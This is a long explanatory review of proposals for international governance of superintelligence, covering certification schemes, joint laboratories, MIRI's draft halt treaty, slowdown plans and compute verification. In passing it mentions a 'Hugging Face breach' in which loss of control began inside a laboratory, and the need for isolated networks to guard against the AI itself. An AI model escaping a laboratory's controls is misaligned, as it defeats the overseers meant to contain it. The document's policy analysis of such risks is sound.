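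Certified countries now use their own trade laws to stop importing the developer's model and any product with that model in its supply chain. A software company in a certified country that built its product on the model must switch to another model or lose its export markets. Countries that export AI chips stop selling them to Norland. Norland has lost customers and future growth, but the chips it already has keep working, and the model that caused the concern stays on its servers.

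Neighbouring Sudland, also invented, buys a lot from Norland and would like to continue. In the weaker version of the scheme it could do so, and others might follow. In the stronger version, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can hold a certificate, so Sudland would risk its own certificate by continuing to buy. States normally struggle to coordinate to punish a cheat, because each would rather leave the cost to others. The stronger version makes punishment the default, so states would have to coordinate to waive it.

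A country of Norland's size would probably give in. The United States or China might not, because other countries need their markets and their AI. Trager and colleagues admit that if a few key markets left, the stronger version could turn into the weaker one or fail altogether.

The scheme has a more basic gap for ASI because it covers only civilian AI. Norland could move the project into its defence ministry, and the IAIO would have no say. Trager and colleagues accept this limit because private companies lead the field and military agreements take longer, and they hope that civilian rules will provide practice for military ones. That is reasonable for today's commercial models, but a government that thought it was close to ASI would have strong reasons to make the project secret. It might also decide that ASI was worth the lost exports. In the invented payoffs above, a lone racer gained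 only 1 more than it would from mutual restraint. If it expected to gain 50, no trade sanction would come close to offsetting the gain.

The IAIO would also have to define a safe system before it could certify any jurisdiction's rules. Aviation regulators learned from accidents, but the IAIO could not wait for accidents involving ASI. Border controls are also weaker for AI, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but cannot easily stop a copied model.

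### A framework convention with protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes starting with a broader treaty. States would agree on three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing global risks, and making legitimate decisions about the future of the technology. The third aim includes deciding whether and under what conditions to build systems that vastly surpass people. Separate protocols would then deal with particular problems, such as access to AI or its military uses.

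Their first priority is a protocol on public safety and security, which would sort AI into four tiers. Low-risk systems would need no international rules. Developers of higher-risk systems would need licences under common standards, much as in Trager's scheme. Only a joint international laboratory could build or run very high-risk systems. Nobody could build systems in the top tier, which pose an extreme risk to humanity, until sufficient safety measures existed. The protocol would also set up a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to write standards and monitor states, the laboratory, and a way to settle disputes.

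ASI would belong in one of the top two tiers, and the choice of tier would determine whether it is built jointly or not at all. The council would presumably have to decide on the commission's advice, with the same scientific uncertainty that a climate-style panel would face. A model's capabilities can also surprise its developers, so a project might move up a tier only after they had trained the model.

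The ozone treaties are the encouraging precedent for this approach. American chemical companies supported the Montreal Protocol partly because they wanted foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. Climate negotiators used the same approach less successfully. They agreed a framework convention in 1992 and binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol five years later, but the United States never ratified the protocol and China had no target under it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to agree the AI convention and its first protocols as soon as possible, starting with a core group if necessary. They say the safety protocol must eventually cover every country, because a single state outside it could build the system the others had forbidden.

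### From CERN to a single AGI laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 member states. Most of them could not afford the largest accelerators alone, and the discoveries had little immediate commercial or military value, so members had little reason to keep them to themselves. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has the United States, China and Russia among its members, which shows that rivals can share a laboratory. The project is more than a decade behind its original schedule.

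The comparison works best for a laboratory that studies safety and does not compete to build the most capable systems. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would bring together leading researchers, give them plenty of computing power, and negotiate access to companies' models. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, so Ho and colleagues suggest letting people hold posts in both places. Companies might also refuse access for fear of having their models copied. But researchers can test for dangerous abilities through an ordinary remote connection, and those who need to study a model's inner workings can often use an older model.

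A laboratory that built AGI would be much less like CERN, because its product would have enormous commercial and military value, it could not safely publish everything, and private companies would already be ahead of it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) addresses the last problem by proposing that the laboratory be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else, but not work on narrow AI, and would share the benefits among themselves.

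A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), adds closed facilities, security clearances and an isolated computer network. A global cap on training compute would keep everyone else from catching up, so MAGIC's researchers could study how to control powerful systems without racing anyone. They would build such systems only after world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. MAGIC depends on the ban, because without it MAGIC would be one more competitor. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address how states would agree on the ban or enforce it.

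### The Intelsat precedent

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research organisation Forethought prefers a precedent from the satellite industry. The paper recounts that the United States led in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a global network alone, but chose to share one, mainly because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. A commercial network run by the telephone company AT&T would probably have served only rich countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat, which launched its first satellite the next year and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

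Members invested money, paid to use the system and shared the returns. Votes depended on expected use, so the United States began with about 60 per cent, and the rules kept it above half. For important decisions it needed another 12.5 per cent, which required the support of at least some Europeans. On certain matters, including budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

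Intelsat's main achievement was being set up quickly. Its founders negotiated in a small group, outside the UN, and signed an interim agreement that put off the hardest arguments. The United States gave up some control later, under the permanent agreement in force from 1973, which capped its vote at 40 per cent and took management away from the American company that had run the system. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

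Forethought acknowledges that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did, and that governments have been much less involved in developing it. It also notes that the United States now depends more on allies, above all for chips, which gives them more bargaining power. A more serious difference for ASI is that a rival project could be dangerous, whereas the Soviet Union endangered nobody when it stayed out of Intelsat and started a rival network in 1971. Intelsat's members wanted to build something quickly, but members of an ASI project might have to stop and confirm that outsiders had stopped too.

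### Votes and profits in an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty based on the precedent and warns that many details are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and large companies could invest later. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. The 1,000 chips that would reach Trager's threshold in a month would take about 80 years to reach this limit.

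| Shareholder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors | 23% |

Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies get none. The United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to build into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent of the equity, barely enough to pass a major decision, and any four of them could block one.

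These checks are weaker than they appear. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and shares without votes did not count towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement for the founders' consent, which appears in the summary of the proposal but not in the voting rule of the draft treaty.

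Countries that refrained from large training runs would share 10 per cent of the profits, even if they never joined the project. They would also get cheap but restricted access to the models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the profit share would be split equally among countries and half according to population. If the project made a hypothetical profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries qualified, a country of 10 million people would get about $325 million, or $32 a person. One with 1.4 billion people would get nearly $9 billion, but only about $6 a person. Countries that defied the limit on training runs would get nothing and lose all trade in AI.

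### Power, secrets and speed

Forethought responds to the objection that a single laboratory would concentrate power by arguing that the most likely alternatives are private companies or an American government project, and that the government project would have even fewer outside checks. It also proposes physical safeguards, including a switch that would let leaders of every founding country shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, which could be unlocked only if two thirds of them agreed.

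This is a good reply to people who would otherwise accept a national project, but a weaker one to those who prefer several competing, regulated companies. Forethought itself cites concentration of power as a main reason for hesitation. The safeguards would also be weakest when they mattered most, because half the chips would be on American territory, and once a model was running there, a government willing to break the treaty could try to seize the buildings and disable the switches.

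Every additional member adds people and places to protect against leaks. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. A reader who commented on an online copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep a multilateral project from spreading the technology, and that this alone could rule out such a project. The comment gives no evidence for this intuition, but Forethought had left the question for future work.

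The usual proposals for preventing theft from a joint laboratory are to admit few members, divide up the information and adopt military-grade security. A government-backed project might well be harder to steal from than a private company is today. An isolated network would also guard against the AI itself, a realistic concern since the Hugging Face breach. But if secrecy keeps members from seeing what the laboratory is doing, they cannot check that it is keeping to the agreement.

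The project could also bring ASI closer. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it gains a lead long enough to let it pause at dangerous moments. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive earlier as a result. This trade-off makes sense only if the project gets far ahead and its members then agree to pause.

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the benefit of a merger depends heavily on how those outside it react. With five teams that do not know their own capability, μ = 1 and enmity of one half, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If four of them merge and enmity stays the same, the two remaining teams take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. If the merger alarms the fifth team so much that enmity doubles, the risk is 50 per cent, little better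 than before. The model assumes evenly matched teams, so it leaves out the long lead that Forethought hopes for.

In practice that would probably be China. Forethought invites China to join and keeps Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make joining easier. China would still have to give up its own largest training runs in return for a minority stake in a project that the United States could run on most matters. If China refused, the main penalty would be exclusion from trade in AI and advanced chips, and American export controls already keep it from getting the best chips.

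## Agreements to halt or slow superintelligence, and agencies to enforce them

Rather than build ASI in a joint laboratory, states could agree to pause or slow its development and set up an agency to enforce the agreement. Supporters of such agreements usually cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. In 1946 governments tried and failed to put all nuclear technology under international ownership, and in 1957 they settled for a system of inspections.

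### What the nuclear precedent offers

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, from the uranium mines onward, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

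Baruch's plan relied on ownership because the advisers who drew up the first version, led by David Lilienthal, doubted that inspectors alone could police national programmes. The same plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material. If only the authority may enrich uranium, anyone else who does so is breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then work out controls. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still held the only bombs. Stalin also refused to give up the veto, and the United States would not disarm in return for a promise alone. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,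 but it got no further in the Security Council. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has much weaker powers. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors count, weigh, seal and film it. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb and times its inspections to detect the loss of that much. If a country's declarations don't match what inspectors find, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council.

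The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot impose sanctions or force its way into a country. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites until after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a weapon in 2006. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. They include the United States and China, the two countries that an agency for ASI would have to inspect first.

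### OpenAI's agency for superintelligence

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short OpenAI post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposes an international authority modelled on the IAEA. The authority would inspect any project above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether it met safety standards, and restrict how the developer deployed and secured its systems. It would not cover weaker models, and each country would decide what an AI may say. The post does not give a figure for the threshold or explain what would happen to a developer that refused inspection.

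They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year, an idea that returned in 2026. But they opposed a halt, arguing that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. The agency OpenAI proposed would therefore supervise the building of ASI.

### A draft treaty to halt it

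The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California has long warned that ASI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI researchers, proposes a 15-article treaty that would stop work towards ASI until it can proceed safely, possibly for decades. The researchers describe their numbers as best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

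Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the treaty. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that handles the details. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan could follow the rules without signing. It already does this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepting IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

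Scher and colleagues want a global pause because they expect one limited to fewer countries to gain little time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Each party would promise not to develop ASI, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a machine for that ability, so the working rules cover things that inspectors can count. Unauthorised training above the limits would be treated as an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer's purpose, much as Lilienthal's advisers wanted to treat unauthorised enrichment.

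| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Trager and colleagues would require a licence to train a model at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold at which MIRI's ban begins. Forethought would let members of its project train models with a thousand times as much compute without asking permission. MIRI's ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Because many of these are free to download and the copies couldn't be recalled, people could keep using them but could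 not substantially retrain them. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

The limit on computing power is low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict dangerous abilities directly, but they use computing power as a proxy.

### Chips and research

Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval to move them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about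 a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster just below the size limit could therefore train a model that should have been monitored, but would struggle to train a banned one.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Council could cap annual production so that no country builds up a stockpile. The IAEA does similar monitoring at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Chips are harder to supervise than uranium. A seal can show that nobody has opened a container, but a chip must keep running to be useful, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. If they could not, the owner would have to switch the chip off.

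These limits would weaken if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The banned level is 100 times the monitored one, so at that rate, training too small to require reporting could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs in a little over four years. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brought gains equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

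The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, allow training outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips and the ways of making them. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

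American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might be feasible for the roughly 5,000 researchers at leading AI companies, but it would be much harder for the 70,000 or so people who attend the main AI conferences, let alone the millions with basic training. It could also face legal problems. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear knowledge as secret from the moment of its creation, but its Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates free speech.

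### Enforcement, outsiders and the way out

A party that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the Council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. Approval would require consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model this procedure, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote against it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

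Baruch refused to allow a veto over punishment and lost Soviet support. MIRI's draft allows a veto over inspections, which should make it easier for the United States and China to sign but harder for them to check each other's compliance. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' intelligence agencies to do some of this checking instead, with help from whistleblowers, who would be entitled to protection and asylum.

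Parties would normally respond to a violation with diplomacy, sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of work towards ASI could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It would not need the Council's permission, but it would have to publish its reasons as soon as security allowed and stop once the threat was over. The Council would review the attack afterwards, and other parties would agree in advance not to retaliate.

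Countries that never joined could face the same attacks. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment, and would also control sales of many ordinary chips. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors could see how it was used.

A party could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for so strict an exit rule. The rule would stop a country from building up its capacity as a member and then leaving with it, as long as the country cooperated during the notice period.

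The treaty would have no end date, and its articles contain no test for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues separately suggest some conditions for lifting it: years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, a consensus that the methods would work for ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. The United States and China would both have to agree to any change. Parties would hold a review conference every three years, but it could not end the halt by itself.

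The first steps in their hypothetical path to this treaty are much smaller. The US and Chinese leaders would declare that neither country will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on the other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The two governments would then share information about their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. Binding limits would follow once both governments had tested ways to verify compliance.

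### Other ways to stop or slow down

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed a long halt a year earlier in *A Narrow Path*. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a ban but does not describe a treaty. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, seeks narrower bans.

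Two proposals from 2026 would slow development. A report covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China within a deal among all the major powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that developers improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | For how long | Who decides |
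|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards ASI | Until it is safe, possibly decades | The United States and China, by consensus |
| *A Narrow Path* | ASI and other AI that people cannot control | 20 years | Individual countries, then an international oversight system |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
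| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and behaviours still to be agreed | Not specified | Governments, by the end of 2026 |
| Report covered by Axios | Racing; slow progress towards superintelligence could continue | Perhaps a decade | The major powers |
| Amodei | No halt; limits on the rate of progress | Perhaps an extra year or two | Companies and democratic governments first, then wider talks |

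ControlAI's plan starts with national laws, so a country could act before a treaty exists. Its 20 years are a target that depends on "correct execution", and the international institutions come in a later phase. The group's founder, Miotti, now puts the treaty at the centre. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This argument depends on governments agreeing about the danger, because a government that thought the risk small and the advantage large would see its interest differently.

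The *Statement on Superintelligence* is only one sentence long, which helps explain how widely it spread. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the Trump ally Steve Bannon signed alongside Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or whether public support must come from one country or all of them. In a 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one way to put the prohibition into practice, but signing the statement was not an endorsement of compute limits or air strikes.

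Supporters of the red-lines call include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and the Chinese frontier-model developer Z.ai. The call does not commit them to any particular line. The organisers offer examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, banning the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, and banning the manipulation of large populations with AI that is more persuasive than human experts. None of these would by itself prevent a developer from building ASI.

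The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because governments have already accepted some. They cite a US-China understanding on nuclear weapons and a UNESCO text, adopted by 193 states, that rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance. Neither is a binding treaty, but the organisers want "robust enforcement mechanisms". None of the three arrangements states made in 2026 amounts to the enforceable red lines the organisers wanted by the end of the year.

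Under the plan covered by Axios, companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. This would give governments more time to deal with job losses, concentrated power and the danger of losing control of AI. MIRI's draft would keep AI at roughly its present level until governments decided they knew how to go further safely.

Amodei's plan is the least restrictive. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, outside evaluators would first get the same kind of access as employees, so they could check a company's training as well as its finished models. Frontier companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. The third step would be talks with authoritarian governments. Amodei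 says the Hugging Face breach and signs that AI is speeding up its own development helped convince him.

He also wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States. Baruch's plan had a similar difficulty, in that the leader would keep its advantage while asking its rival to accept controls. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

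Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators at OpenAI too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about loss of control inside a laboratory, where the Hugging Face breach began.

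*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and argued that the risks depend heavily on how people build and govern AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" and that by racing towards superintelligence, the company encourages others to do the same. The two disagree about whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe enough on the present path. If it can, an extra year or two could be very valuable. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe enough, and warn that even a five-year pause might be too short.

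### Cheating and sudden withdrawal

A state could join a halt and continue work in secret, or wait until the others had stopped and then openly break the rules. MIRI's draft guards better against secret work than against open violation, because it leaves the largest data centres in place. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for a small cluster, 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than three hours and reach 10²⁶ in under two weeks. Passing the limit would not produce ASI, and nobody knows how much further a country would have to go. But other governments might have only days to respond, and the draft gives a suspected violator five days to explain itself.

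Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild its supply. They decided that existing AI was too useful to give up and that inspections backed by force would probably be enough. They also mention stronger safeguards that negotiators could add, such as switches that let American and Chinese officials permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences.

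Scher and colleagues also expect leaders who understand the danger to have little wish to cheat, since winning a race to build an uncontrollable machine would not benefit them. This argument is persuasive for governments that share MIRI's view of the risk, but less so for a government that signs under pressure without believing it, or that later becomes convinced its own scientists have solved the problem. Scher and colleagues concede that covert state projects could defeat the agreement, and that fear of such a project could lead other leaders to abandon the halt and build ASI themselves.

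### The cost of waiting

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, better AI could save some of the people who would die during a long halt. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would deprive the world of useful AI capabilities, but argue that people could keep today's models and develop AI for particular purposes, including medicine. They also argue that the loss would be justified even if the chance of human extinction were 10 per cent.

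The comparison depends on that 10 per cent, which is a rough summary of expert opinion. Their hope that research restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI also looks optimistic. They acknowledge that some processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips, so a ban on research into better ways to make AI chips could hold back ordinary electronics.

*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* (2024) proposes a conditional treaty that would let developers continue if they could show a regulator that the annual risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent (one in 50,000). The proposal describes this as the limit society accepts for nuclear reactors. Such a treaty would preserve more of AI's benefits than a halt if developers could calculate the risk. Reactor engineers can work from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable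 figures for an AI system more capable than any yet built. An honest regulator might therefore have to refuse every application near the threshold, and the treaty would then work much like a halt.

### Enforcement and war

Any member of MIRI's proposed coalition could bomb a data centre on evidence that it considered credible. Scher and colleagues argue that states already take such action when they feel threatened enough, and that written rules make the threat of attack clearer and harder to abuse. The precedents they cite include the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

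Unlike Iraq and Iran, the governments most likely to build ASI have nuclear weapons, so the treaty carries the same risk of nuclear war as the sabotage plan of Hendrycks and colleagues. The promise not to retaliate would not bind a country outside the treaty, and a member under attack might ignore it. Scher and colleagues also rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers dispute whether that right permits an attack on a threat that is still developing.

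The Council's review would protect least against strikes by its own members. The Council needs consensus to act, so the United States could veto a finding that an American strike was unjustified, and China could do the same for a Chinese strike. An inspection that neither country could veto would give both a safer way to settle a suspicion before anyone considered force.

### A halt that never ends

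Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long the safety problems will take to solve. Governments could end it sooner if the safety work went well. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, contrasts this timeline with plans to race ahead of China, which might leave only a couple of months for the same work. Researchers could still study existing models during the halt, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations.

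However, some safety problems may appear only in more capable systems, which the treaty would prevent anyone from building, so researchers might be unable to produce the evidence needed to lift the ban. Either the United States or China could also keep the halt in place for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear that the other would gain more from ASI. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has a similar problem, because a determined minority of scientists could deny that a consensus existed.

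A long halt would also give governments wide powers to monitor chips and researchers, which Scher and colleagues admit an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of ASI. They propose narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards, though these would be weakest in countries whose courts and press cannot challenge the government.

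Treaties without an end date often end anyway. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. A halt on ASI could collapse in the same way long before anyone had solved the safety problem. A halt could also outlast its purpose. Negotiators could reduce that risk by specifying in the treaty the conditions for lifting the halt and who would judge whether they had been met.

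## How compliance could be verified

Halts, slowdowns and certification schemes all depend on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In the payoff example above, a sanction deterred racing only in proportion to the chance that someone imposed it. Governments cannot impose a sanction for a violation they have not noticed.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in an Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, three based on hardware and three on people, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. They expect that determined states could get around the hardware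 methods until engineers have solved a long list of problems. Ansari (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

### Why most proposals count chips

Developers build frontier AI from algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms are easy to copy and take up almost no space, so inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. Advanced chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and 10,000 of them draw about as much electricity as a small town. Governments can therefore look for large clusters, restrict chip sales, and measure how many operations the chips perform. Electricity use would be a less reliable measure because electricity has so many other uses.

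Computing power is only a proxy for danger. In a brief summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board says verification should also cover what a system can do and whether its developer has tested its safety properly. A count of operations shows neither. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove a model stayed under the limit on operations and still not know whether the limit made anyone safer.

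*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: keeping registered chips within the rules, registering new chips as factories make them, and finding existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

### From operations to days

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an Nvidia H100's advertised peak for the arithmetic common in training. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to perform 10²² operations, and a hundred times as long to perform 10²⁴.

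| Operations | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 5,000 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The times Scher and colleagues give for their draft treaty are about 60% shorter because they imply about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a speed chips can approach with less precise arithmetic.

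The first two rows are the monitoring threshold and the ban in MIRI's draft. The third is the ban in ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals. Inspectors would have to worry about a site with 1,000 chips under the MIRI limit, but could concentrate on much larger sites under ControlAI's.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, a model that used to take 10²⁴ operations will take 10²³. Sixteen chips could then train it in six months instead of five years, and 100,000 chips in 42 minutes instead of seven hours. A developer who stays just within a limit of 10²⁴ could build what used to take 10²⁵. The treaty would then permit much more capable AI than its drafters intended, even though nobody had broken or amended it.

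To restore the original protection, the parties would have to cut the training limit to 10²³ and the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to one or two. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the parties would have to make similar cuts about every two years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be a concern. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

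Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This approach suits dangers such as AI-assisted hacking, which better security can reduce. It would help much less with ASI, unless weaker systems could somehow defend people against it.

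### Chip registers and the supply chain

A register would record each AI chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction. New chips are easier to track because few firms make their main components. TSMC makes the processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to fast memory, and only three firms produce that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips with existing methods and, as a last resort, halt production at any factory they could not monitor. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is a large omission because China is trying to build its own supply of AI chips.

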